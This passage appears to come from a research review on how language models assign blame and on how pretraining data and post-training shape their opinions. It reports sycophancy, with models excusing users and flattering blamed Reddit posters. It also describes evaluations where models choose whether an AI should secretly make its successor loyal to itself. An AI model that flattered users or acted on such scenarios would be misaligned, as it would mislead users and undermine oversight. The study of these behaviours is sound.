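It is hard to say whether a model is too aggressive in a war game, partly because few people have played the same game. Judgments of everyday quarrels are easier to compare, because thousands of people have already judged them online and researchers can give models the same stories. Researchers can also use these stories to test the prediction that, if models absorb harshness from online text, they will blame people more often than humans do and punish them more readily.

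### How a Reddit forum assigns blame

On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", people describe a conflict from their own lives and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other members answer with one of five verdicts:

- YTA ("You're the Asshole"): the poster is at fault.
- NTA ("Not the Asshole"): the other party is at fault.
- ESH ("Everyone Sucks Here"): both are at fault.
- NAH ("No Assholes Here"): neither is at fault.
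- INFO: the post leaves out something important.

The verdict in the comment with the highest vote score becomes the official one.

This procedure records the votes of Reddit users who chose to read about strangers' quarrels, so it doesn't measure public opinion. They vote anonymously, and nobody knows their mix of ages or countries. A comment posted early has more time to collect votes. A post that splits readers 55 to 45 can get the same official verdict as one on which they all agree. Readers also hear only the poster's side.

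In *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) collected 10,826 posts from October 2022 to March 2023, along with 476,183 comments that gave a verdict. The forum sided with the poster in 76.4% of cases and blamed the poster alone in 17%. Siding with the poster means blaming the other party, so the forum blamed at least one person in about 95% of cases. It found nobody at fault in only about 2%.

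### Seven models judge the same posts

Sachdeva and van Nuenen gave seven models all the posts and the forum's definitions of the verdicts. As far as they could tell, the posts were newer than the models' training data, so the models couldn't have memorized the answers.

| | Only the poster at fault | Only the other party at fault | Other verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | 17% | 76% | 7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 31% | 55% | 13% |
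| GPT-4 | 13% | 75% | 12% |
| Claude Haiku | 8% | 87% | 5% |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 7% | 88% | 5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 79% | 1% | 20% |
| Mistral 7B | 6% | 8% | 86% |
| Gemma 7B | 15% | 61% | 24% |

Only GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 blamed the poster alone more often than the forum did. Llama 2's verdicts look extremely harsh but barely count as judgments. When it judged the same posts three times, its answers agreed at only 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It also blamed posters about as consistently when few commenters did as when many did. Mistral found both parties or neither at fault in three-quarters of its verdicts. All these models learned largely from web text, so harshness in that text can't by itself explain such different results. The models are also several generations old.

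GPT-4 came closest to the forum, but its agreement score was only 0.34. The score discounts agreement by chance, which matters because a program that answered "NTA" to every post would match the forum 76% of the time. Verdicts chosen by more models also tended to be chosen by more of the forum's commenters, so the models' disagreements were not all noise. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, by Russo, Nozza and colleagues, compared models with the full spread of human judgments on 1,618 real dilemmas and found that models reproduced those judgments only when people largely agreed.

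The forum and the models can also reach the same verdict in very different tones. One woman refused to buy emergency contraception for her 18-year-old sister, who was too anxious to ask a shop assistant for it. The top comment called this "dangerously stupid" and blamed her. GPT-3.5 also blamed her, but wrote of a "lack of empathy". Claude Haiku sided with her and called her "a caring sibling". A toxicity classifier would probably rate the Reddit comment as more toxic than either model's answer, although GPT-3.5 agreed with the comment about who was at fault.

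The forum's commenters and every model except Llama 2 were less likely to side with the poster when their explanations mentioned harm. The models appealed to fairness more often than the commenters did and to feelings less often.

### Siding with the person who asks

Several of these models were more lenient towards the poster than the forum was, which may be a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Social Sycophancy* with 2,000 posts in which the forum had blamed the poster and 2,000 in which it hadn't. Eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, cleared an average of 42% of the posters whom the forum had blamed, with rates from 18% to 65%. One poster had left bags of trash hanging on a tree because the park had no bins. Forum members replied that visitors should take their trash home, but GPT-4o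 called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

The 42% figure doesn't prove that models are lenient overall, since a model that flipped a coin would clear 50% of these posters. Mistakes in the other direction could also offset it. On the forum as a whole, 17% of posts end in blame for the poster alone, so clearing 42% of those posters would remove about 7 guilty verdicts per 100 posts. Blaming 9% of the posters whom the forum sided with would add about 7 back.

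A better test uses two accounts of one conflict. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used 1,591 posts in which the forum had sided with the poster, each paired with a version told by the other party. The models could answer only "YTA" or "NTA". Since "NTA" blames the other side, giving that answer to both people is contradictory. SmolLM3, a small open model, answered "NTA" to both for 61% of the pairs, Olmo 3 for 88% and Tülu 3 for nearly all of them.

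These results suggest that the models favor whoever is asking. Each time such a model excuses the user, it blames someone who isn't there to reply, so it isn't lenient in general. However, the two-answer format may exaggerate the contradiction. It had no option for judging neither person at fault, which might explain some of the cases where a model chose "NTA" twice.

Rates of sycophancy also depend on how researchers access a model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) gave models the same 1,000 posts through the chat interface ordinary users see and through the programming interface researchers often use. Results from one interface may therefore not hold for the other.

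Users seem to like being told that they are right. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when users mentioned manipulation or deception. Participants who received sycophantic answers were less willing to repair a conflict and more convinced that they were right, but they rated the answers higher in quality. A developer who rewards answers that users rate highly may therefore train a model to excuse users' behavior.

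### A preference for inaction

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared what GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and a representative sample of 285 Americans said someone should do in moral dilemmas. Thirteen dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, set costs and benefits against moral rules. Nine others, such as whether to save water in a drought, set self-interest against the common good.

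In the moral dilemmas, the models usually preferred inaction, and did so more strongly than the participants. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that this held whether or not acting would break a moral rule, so strictness about rules doesn't fully explain the preference.

In the dilemmas about the common good, the models were more altruistic than people, but almost only when the altruistic choice required no action. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a person who hates their job but helps many people by doing it. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it didn't.

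Two further studies, with 474 and 491 participants, found the same preference for inaction in the models and a separate preference for answering "no". Suppose a roommate needs help while you are on an important call. A researcher can ask "Do you leave the call to help?" or "Do you stay on the call?" If a model answers yes to the first question 30% of the time and yes to the second 40% of the time, it chooses to help in 30% of cases with the first question and 60% with the second, although only the wording has changed.

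The third study adapted its dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole". People's answers differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between the two wordings, while the gap for the four models ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers also changed when the option labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgments don't hold up.

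A model that prefers inaction would favor keeping a country's current policy on the death penalty, whether or not it executes prisoners, so the preference can lead to harsh judgments as well as mild ones. The preference also doesn't appear in every setting, since several post-trained models readily launched nuclear weapons in the games described earlier.

### The death penalty and political violence

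Little research has compared models' views on punishment with survey results. In *Decoding the Mind of Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash answered yes-or-no questions in four languages. The table shows their average answers, where −1 is a consistent no and 1 is a consistent yes.

| Question | Model | Japanese | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it better to have the death penalty? | GPT-4o mini | −0.6 | −1 | −1 | −0.9 |
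| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Should the law punish assisted suicide? | GPT-4o mini | 1 | −1 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Should the law punish psychological harassment? | GPT-4o mini | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Contrary to the simple prediction, both models opposed the death penalty in every language. A tendency to answer "no" could explain only part of this, because both models consistently supported legal punishment for harassment. On assisted suicide, both switched positions in Japanese. The same model can therefore seem lenient or punitive depending on the offense and the language.

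It isn't clear how far these answers are from public opinion, because the Supreme Court survey described earlier measured only whether people thought lethal injection was constitutional. Someone can think a punishment is constitutional and still oppose it. The documents in Dolma leaned against lethal injection, so the models' opposition to the death penalty could come from their corpora as well as from post-training.

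No study appears to have compared current models' views on political violence or self-defense with a representative survey. The nearest evidence on policing is the partisan scores described earlier, which don't show how much force a model would accept. The survey experiment about an invented political murder would be a good starting point because it asks about one specific act. Researchers would need to ask each question in two opposite ways, such as "Was the shooter justified?" and "Was the shooter wrong?" A model that strongly prefers to answer "no" would seem to condemn the murder when asked the first question and excuse it when asked the second.

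### Base models and assistants

If the leniency comes from post-training, base models should show less of it. Yang and colleagues tested this on three models at several stages of training, using the 2,000 posts in which the forum had blamed the poster. GPT-4o judged whether each answer emotionally validated the poster, for example by calling their feelings understandable. Human replies did so 6.7% of the time.

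| Model | Base | After instruction tuning | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 7% | 61% | 52% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5% | 74% | 82% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 10% | 56% | 53% |

Most of the increase had occurred by the end of instruction tuning on example dialogues. The next stage, preference training, teaches a model to favor the answers that raters prefer. It raised the rate further for Olmo 3 but lowered it for the other two models. Human preferences may still have contributed to the earlier increase, because many of the example dialogues were written by large commercial models that had already been through preference training.

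The base models' validation rates were low partly because many of their answers were incoherent. When the researchers counted only coherent and relevant answers, the rates rose to between 14% and 20%, still far below the rates after instruction tuning. But validation measures sympathy, and a sympathetic answer can still tell the poster to apologize.

The base models' one-word verdicts don't show how the models judge blame, because each model gave almost the same answer to every post. SmolLM3's base version cleared 0.2% of these posters, and Olmo 3's cleared 99.7%. A researcher who looked only at these verdicts could wrongly conclude that pretraining makes models very harsh or very lenient, depending on the model.

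Models showed some deference before post-training. The base models accepted the poster's description of the situation in 82% to 90% of their answers, compared with 65% of human replies. A model trained to continue text may accept the claims in that text unless it has also been trained to challenge them.

Cheung and colleagues also compared three versions of one model, Llama 3.1. The chat version strongly preferred inaction and the answer "no". The pretrained version showed neither bias, but this is weak evidence on its own because a model that answered at random wouldn't show them either. Centaur, a version that other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments, also showed neither bias, and random answers are a less likely explanation there because Centaur had learned from people's choices. The biases therefore seem to come from training for chat and not from further training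 in general, though the comparison covers only one family of models.

An earlier result also suggests this. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (2024) reports that most models were uncertain in ambiguous moral situations, but four large commercial models with extensive training on human preferences made firm and similar choices. These four also differed from the rest in size and training data, so preference training may not be the only reason.

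The simple prediction therefore fails for most of the assistants in these studies, which tend to excuse the user and recommend doing nothing. Harsh text may still have affected the base models. In their longer answers, those models sympathized with blamed posters nearly as rarely as the human commenters did, as one would expect if they had learned to write like commenters. Testing whether that makes them harsher than the public would require having a representative sample of people judge the same posts and training a second base model without the forum's text.

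## Filtering and reweighting the training text

Before training, a developer who suspects that a corpus is skewed can remove pages or whole sources, change how much each kind of text counts, rewrite or label documents, or add new ones. Researchers have tried all of these on small models. Most of them wanted to make models less rude or get them to refuse harmful requests, so their results provide little direct evidence about models' opinions on war or punishment.

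Commercial developers rarely explain which methods they use. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) reviewed 55 technical reports and found that those for GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2 mentioned no method of filtering harmful text before pretraining. The newer *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the removal of duplicates, sexual content and unneeded personal data, and defers filters for other specific harms. None of the listed categories concerns political opinion.

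### Removing toxic pages

The most common idea is to score every page with a toxicity classifier and discard those above a cutoff. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on differently prepared text. They trained some of these on C4, a public web corpus, after filtering it with the toxicity classifier Perspective. The table compares those models with one trained on all of C4.

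| Perspective cutoff | Share of C4 kept | Change in question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |

Heavily filtering out toxic pages produced models that wrote less toxic text but were worse at recognizing it. They also answered questions less well, even on subjects unrelated to toxicity. Longpre and colleagues suggest that these models may have had less text to learn from, but that can't be the only reason, because question answering improved by 1.7% when the researchers instead removed the 8% of pages with the lowest toxicity scores. Pages with high toxicity scores also tended to score higher for quality, which may explain part of the loss. The researchers trained each version only once, so differences of about 1% may be due to chance.

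Toxicity filters remove far less text than ordinary quality filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier applied both kinds to web text that mentioned known people. Three toxicity classifiers removed between 0.1% and 0.9% of the mentions, while two quality classifiers removed between 11% and 45%. A developer who checks only the toxicity filter may therefore miss the step that changes the corpus most.

### Polite extremists and rude moderates

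A toxicity filter changes the share of extreme positions only if comments expressing them are rude more or less often than other comments. Suppose 1,000 comments discuss a border incident, and 200 of them call for a nuclear strike. If 10% of these and 20% of the other comments are rude, a filter that removes only the rude comments, and all of them, leaves 180 calls for a strike and 640 other comments. The share of calls for a strike rises from 20% to 22%. If half of the calls for a strike are rude instead, the filter leaves 100 of them, and their share falls to 14%.

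The second case is probably closer to the truth, because the Facebook comments described earlier were most toxic on the pages of outlets whose audiences are at either end of the political spectrum. But a filter would still miss a lot. The Facebook comment that endorsed forced sterilization scored about 0.5, which is below three of the five cutoffs in the table.

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four pretraining filters on individual sentences from Common Crawl. One sentence accused the Democratic Party of using asylum as a cover for bringing in huge numbers of foreigners to gain votes. It contained no insult, and no filter flagged it, but three guardrail models, which developers use to screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs, all flagged it as unsafe.

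Developers can build a classifier to catch such a sentence, but they have to decide which political claims to keep out of a model's training text. Two students who reviewed 500 of the sentences often preferred to keep political text. They gave the loss of a political viewpoint as a reason for keeping 54 sentences, and slanted political framing as a reason for removing 17. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged, but the researchers chose many sentences because the filters and guardrails disagreed on them, so a random sample would probably have given a lower figure.

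Filters also remove harmless text, and more of it from some groups than from others. The developers of C4 originally discarded every page containing a word from a blocklist of mostly sexual and offensive terms. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) used a model trained on 60 million tweets to estimate which variety of English each page was written in.

| Variety of English | Pages removed by the blocklist |
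|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

Only 31% of the discarded pages fell into clusters that were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics, including debates on same-sex marriage.

However, most of the shortage of African American English in the corpus must come from something other than the blocklist. The dialect made up 0.07% of pages after filtering and, judging by the removal rates, only about 0.11% before. The other possible causes are the crawl, earlier filters, and the language model's failure to recognize the dialect on web pages, which differ from tweets.

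Filtering text about violence raises a similar problem. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) introduces a classifier that separates toxic pages from "topical" ones, which discuss a harmful subject without promoting harm. The pages it wrongly flagged were mostly reports on harm. A developer who used such a filter on text about a war might remove eyewitness accounts and news reports along with calls for revenge, leaving the model with less information about what bombing does to people.

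### Removing whole sources

A developer could leave out forums and social media altogether. Longpre and colleagues tested the effect of removing sources from the Pile, a corpus with 22 labeled parts. They grouped the parts into nine categories and trained a new model without each one in turn.

| Category removed | Share of the Pile | Average change in toxic output |
|---|---|---|
| Social | 1.2% | +0.4% |
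| Wikipedia | 2.1% | +4.2% |
| Books | 6.9% | −6.2% |
| OpenWeb | 6.9% | −5.2% |
| Common Crawl | 26.9% | −2.1% |

Removing the social category made almost no difference. The category was very small, but removing Wikipedia, which was not much larger, had a visible effect. With only one run per model, that effect could also be chance. Removing books reduced toxic output the most. Many books contain strong language and erotic scenes, and a filter that selects well-edited text lets them through.

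The experiment measured how the models write, not which policies they support, but it suggests why removing a source may achieve less than a developer expects. Longpre and colleagues found that removing academic papers hardly hurt answers to academic questions, probably because the rest of the web covers the same subjects. Political argument is also spread across blogs, editorials and comment sections, so a corpus without Reddit would still contain plenty of it. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* found similar stances in differently curated corpora, which also suggests that removing a source may have less effect than expected.

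### Adding 4chan to the mix

Removing toxic text may also make a model harder to correct later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on roughly 20 billion tokens of clean text from C4. They kept this text constant and added different amounts of 4chan posts, from 0% to 25% of the total. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic and used Perspective to score the output's toxicity from 0 to 100.

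| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity without 4chan | Toxicity with 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Training on 4chan posts made the untreated model more toxic, but it made every treatment work better. One treatment was steering, which pushes a model's internal activations away from the direction associated with toxic text. Weak steering of the model trained on 4chan posts was more effective than strong steering of the model trained without them, and it did less damage to the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Most of the benefit was not visible when instruction tuning was the only treatment.

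Li and colleagues' explanation is that a network has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. If a model was trained on few toxic examples, its direction for toxicity may be entangled with those for unrelated concepts, and steering the model away from toxicity disturbs those concepts too. With more examples, the direction becomes more distinct. But toxicity after steering was lowest when 4chan made up 10% of the training text, and it rose again at higher shares.

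The posts came from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, so this is one of the few experiments that added a known source of extreme political text to pretraining. The researchers tested only toxicity, general ability and resistance to harmful requests, so a model that had learned the board's opinions and then learned to state them politely would count as a success. Asking the same models a set of policy questions before and after steering would show whether it changes the opinions as well as the language.

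### Rewriting harmful pages

A developer can have another model rewrite a page instead of deleting it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). They had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite pages scored 1 to 3 to add context and explain why the content was sensitive. They turned pages scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, then turned those dialogues into articles with a moral lesson.

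They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different combinations of this text, then gave them all the same safety training. After that, nearly all the models refused harmful requests. The researchers then trained them a little further on school mathematics, which often weakens a model's refusals, and tested them again.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
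| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the result slightly worse. Maini and colleagues think this is because a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Rewriting helped, and the refusals and moral lessons helped more, though each step also gave the model additional text.

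Rewriting a page can change its opinions as well as its tone. In one example, the original page was a caption for a postcard of a lynching in Minnesota, followed by a website's standard text about joining the conversation. The new version is a dialogue in which a parent explains to a child that racism led people to do terrible things. The original page doesn't contain this lesson, though few readers would object to it. If the same model rewrote a million pages about sanctions, air strikes and prison sentences, its judgments about what needs a warning would spread through the corpus.

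A narrower instruction can instead leave the original opinion in the text, since the Wikipedia-style paraphrases described earlier usually kept the commenters' claim. The developer therefore has to check both whether the rewriter removed the original opinion and whether it added a new one.

### Labeling text

Developers can label training text by kind instead of removing it. During pretraining, the model learns what usually follows each label. A user or developer can later put a label in the prompt to get that kind of text, or steer the model away from text with an unwanted label.

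Maini and colleagues inserted a special marker at random positions in harmful pages. As the finished model wrote an answer, their program considered several possible continuations at each step and discarded the half most likely to be followed by the marker. Combined with the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons, this method cut the success rate of harmful requests to about 8%. The rate was about 30% when the researchers introduced the marker only in post-training, after standard pretraining.

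Li and colleagues tested two simpler labels on their clean corpus: each document's toxicity score, and a verbal statement of whether the document was toxic. With the score label, prompting for nontoxic text reduced toxicity from 41.4 to 22.0 on one test but only from 31.2 to 28.3 on another. With the verbal label, toxicity fell to 19.0 on the first test and 30.1 on the second. How well the labels work evidently depends on the kind of prompt.

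A label can also identify a source or topic. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compares web addresses, quality scores and topic labels. In the experiment with web addresses described in the first section, Gao and colleagues left out the addresses for the last 10% of training so that the model would also work without them. They also tried replacing the addresses with meaningless codes, which showed that the addresses mainly served to group documents from the same source.

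Labeling training text by source might help a model keep the opinions of a partisan forum separate from everyone else's. But *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that training with labels can make a model worse at working out what kind of text it is reading when the prompt is short. The model may therefore have more trouble telling which sources to follow when it gets a short, unlabeled question about a missile strike. A developer who adds a label to the question is choosing whose opinions the answer will resemble.

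### Adding text on the other side

The largest effect in these experiments came from adding text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied whether stories and warnings about dangerous AI make a model behave like the AI in them. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on four versions of a 500-billion-token corpus, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One version was unfiltered. For another, they removed most discussion of AI using a blocklist, which flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. The other two included synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly in one version and well in the other.

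The models then chose between two actions in each of thousands of scenarios, such as one about whether an AI should secretly make its successor loyal to itself. The scenarios fell into two groups, and the researchers had written synthetic documents for only the first.

| Pretraining text | Bad choices, first group | Bad choices, second group |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
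| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples worked much better than filtering, and the effect carried over to scenarios without matching documents. Some of the effect also remained after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the post-trained model with good examples made the bad choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. After post-training, the model with bad examples also did better than the unfiltered one, which resembles the result with 4chan.

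A developer could try the same approach with war by adding documents in which advisers recommend negotiation. The effect might be weaker, because Tice and colleagues' documents described how AI systems behave, and their test asked a model to act as an AI assistant. A document about a human general gives less direct information about what an assistant should advise. The researchers also produced about 2,800 documents for each scenario in the first group, and no one could write that many for every possible crisis.

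In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, 3-billion-parameter models trained on reflections about an assistant's values throughout pretraining followed those values better than models given the reflections only in midtraining. Adding them only in midtraining also didn't improve the models' choices in dilemmas about AI risk. Tice and colleagues had found that adding text in midtraining alone gave most of the benefit, so it isn't settled how early the text has to be added.

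Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how well the effect of added text lasts through later training. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of text about a charter for sending out trading ships fairly. The model then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the most profitable. When fairness and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers changed 164 of the examples to favor profit over the charter, the model followed the charter 13% of the time.

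The second model retained its knowledge of the charter and endorsed it in conversation about as often as the first. A survey may therefore not show whether a correction to a model's views on war has worked. A developer who added text about restraint might find that the model favors restraint in its survey answers, even though a few contrary examples in post-training have changed what it does in a crisis.

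Developers can add text that favors any cause. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), for instance, describes training models on documents that favor animals. Adding text to correct one skew can also increase another. Suppose 30 of 100 documents call for all-out retaliation, 10 reject any use of force, and 60 are in between. Adding 20 more that reject any use of force balances the two ends at 30 each, but it raises the share of documents with strong positions from 40% (40 of 100) to 50% (60 of 120).

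### Weighting text to match a survey

Pollsters routinely correct unrepresentative samples by giving more weight to people from groups that responded too rarely. A developer could do the same with text. If group k makes up a share p_k of the population and c_k of the corpus, its words need the weight

w_k = p_k / c_k

In the example from the first section, a prolific 5% of people supply 51% of the text (51.28% before rounding), and 80% of them favor a military strike, compared with 30% of other people. To match each group's share of the population, the prolific group's words need a weight of 0.05/0.5128 = 0.0975, and everyone else's need 0.95/0.4872 = 1.95. In training, the developer could keep about a tenth of the prolific group's text and show the model everyone else's text about twice. Weighting lowers support for a strike in the text from 56% to 32.5%, the same as among the public.

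Weighting makes the text less informative, because a small part of it now counts for a lot. Statisticians express this loss as an effective sample size. As a share of the original corpus, it is

1 / Σ (p_k² / c_k) = 1 / (0.05²/0.5128 + 0.95²/0.4872) ≈ 0.54

An average from the weighted text is about as precise as one from an unweighted sample 54% as large, assuming that each piece of text is an independent observation. Posts by the same person aren't independent, so the real precision is lower in both cases. The 54% figure is also only a rough guide to how much a model would lose, because it describes the precision of averages, and a model learns much more from a corpus than average opinions.

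Matching groups of people would correct extremity skew only if the groups differed in how extreme they are. A developer could instead weight documents by the positions they express. In the invented example about retaliation, 80% of the text and 20% of the public expressed one of the two most extreme positions. Documents expressing those positions would need a weight of 0.25, and all others a weight of 4. This would match the survey exactly but reduce the effective sample size to 31% of the actual number of documents.

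### What prevents survey weighting

The calculation assumes that the developer knows who wrote each document. Web pages rarely give an author's age, party or nationality, and *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* calls identifying authors' minority status infeasible and ethically questionable. A model can guess some people's politics from their comments, as described earlier, but its guesses are best for people who write like typical partisans, so it would misjudge the moderates whose writing most needs extra weight. Profiling millions of people's politics without their consent would also seriously invade their privacy.

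Even with perfect information, a developer can't give weight to text that doesn't exist. Suppose the prolific group is 5% of the public, another 45% post less often, and 50% don't post. The strike is favored by 40% of the less active posters and 21% of the silent, which averages to 30% across the two groups. Weighting the prolific group's text at 5% and the other posters' text at 95% gives 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 40% = 42% support, compared with 32.5% among the public. The result is too high because the less active posters' text also stands in for the silent, who are less likely to favor the strike.

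Small groups of writers cause a milder version of this problem. In Pew's 2019 study, people under 30 were 30% of the Twitter users but wrote 4% of the political tweets, so their tweets would need a weight of 7.5. This is feasible, since Olmo 3's training data repeats its best pages seven times, but a few young people who tweet a lot about politics would then represent everyone their age.

Weights also can't correct performative expression, because they change how much a post counts but not the opinion it states.

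Weighting documents by the position they take doesn't require knowing who wrote them, but it does require a survey on every issue and a reliable way to rate each document. Most text about a war doesn't answer a survey question. For example, a history of the siege of Leningrad takes no position on a present-day air strike, and giving it the average weight would be a guess. Models also learn facts and opinions from the same text, so cutting the weight of prolific writers would reduce the influence of some of the most detailed explanations on the web along with the arguments.

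Training text that contains opinions in the desired proportions might not produce answers in those proportions. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 11 datasets, in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. On the questions covered in training, the models' answers were more lopsided than the data. For example, a model trained on 70% Democratic answers would give the Democratic answer to more than 70% of the questions.

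This also happened when the researchers looked at the probabilities of all the answers, not just the most likely one. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers followed the mix closely. On questions outside the training set, the shift was smaller and leveled off when the mix was lopsided. Liu and colleagues changed the post-training data, so changing the pretraining data might have a different effect. In either case, a developer would need to check the finished model against the survey.

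### Which skew each method can change

None of the experiments covered here measured how extreme a model's policy positions were before and after a change to the pretraining text. The entries below on direction and extremity are therefore inferences from how each method works, while most of the entries on toxicity are based on experiments.

| Method | Directional skew | Extremity skew | Toxicity |
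|---|---|---|---|
| Removing toxic pages | Changes if one side is ruder | Falls if extreme posts are ruder, but polite ones remain | Falls |
| Removing sources | Changes if the source leans to one side | Falls if the source is unusually extreme | Depends on the source |
| Adding toxic text and treating the model later | Unknown | Unknown | Falls after treatment |
| Rewriting | Moves towards the rewriter's views | Falls if the rewriter softens positions | Probably falls |
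| Labeling | Depends on the label in the prompt | Depends on the label in the prompt | Falls, but unevenly |
| Adding text | Moves towards the added view | Rises if the added view is extreme | Depends on the added text |
| Weighting by author | Falls if the groups are known and all of them post | Falls under the same conditions | Falls if prolific writers are ruder |
| Weighting by position | Falls on the issues surveyed | Falls on the issues surveyed, if the scale is graded | Little direct effect |

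Weighting documents by their position on a few important issues is the most direct of these methods for a developer worried about calls for war. The weights would come from the same graded survey and document ratings proposed earlier for measuring extremity skew.

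## Instruction tuning and preference training

A developer can also leave the corpus unchanged and correct the model in post-training. This stage uses far less text than pretraining, but it largely determines how an assistant answers. It also gives a lot of influence to a few people: those who write example answers, those who rate answers, and the staff who write the rules for both.

### Whose views enter, and how

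In instruction tuning, a model trains on example dialogues and learns to answer as the assistant in them does. If that assistant declines to take sides on abortion, the model learns to decline too. Human contractors wrote many of the early examples. Other models now write a large share and can pass on their own leanings. In Olmo 3's example dialogues, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by a much wider margin than in its pretraining corpus.

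Preference training starts with comparisons. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. From many such choices, developers train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a score r. The scores should predict the raters' choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

The developer then trains the assistant to produce answers with high scores without moving too far from its starting point. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the approximate result:

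new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

Here β sets how strongly the scores count. Suppose 70% of raters prefer an answer recommending negotiation to one recommending an air strike, and the model, before this training, gave the two answers equally often. With β = 1, it will recommend negotiation 70% of the time. With β = 4, it will do so 97% of the time. The old probability also matters. If the model had recommended negotiation only 5% of the time, training with β = 4 would bring it to 61%. Preference training can therefore make a model almost always give the answer that a modest majority of raters prefer, or leave much of an earlier skew in place.

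Raters judge whole answers, so they may prefer an answer that supports negotiation because it is clearer than the alternative. The reward model can then learn to favor the opinion as well as the clarity.

Written principles can replace some of the raters. In Anthropic's constitutional AI method, a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to a list of principles, then uses the list to choose between answers. The people who write the list decide what counts as better, but the result also depends on how the model interprets words such as "harmful". Anthropic also rewards answers that fit certain character traits. One trait published in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) is answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal.

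### OpinionQA

The best-known test of whose opinions a model reflects is OpinionQA, which Santurkar and colleagues introduced in 2023. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew surveys, along with the answers of the American public and of 60 groups, such as Democrats, widowed people and people with low incomes. The researchers asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs these questions and recorded the probability each model gave to each answer.

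They then used the Wasserstein distance W to measure how far the model's distribution was from the human one. W is the smallest average number of steps that answers must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. With N possible answers, the score for a question is 1 − W/(N − 1), so a perfect match scores 1.

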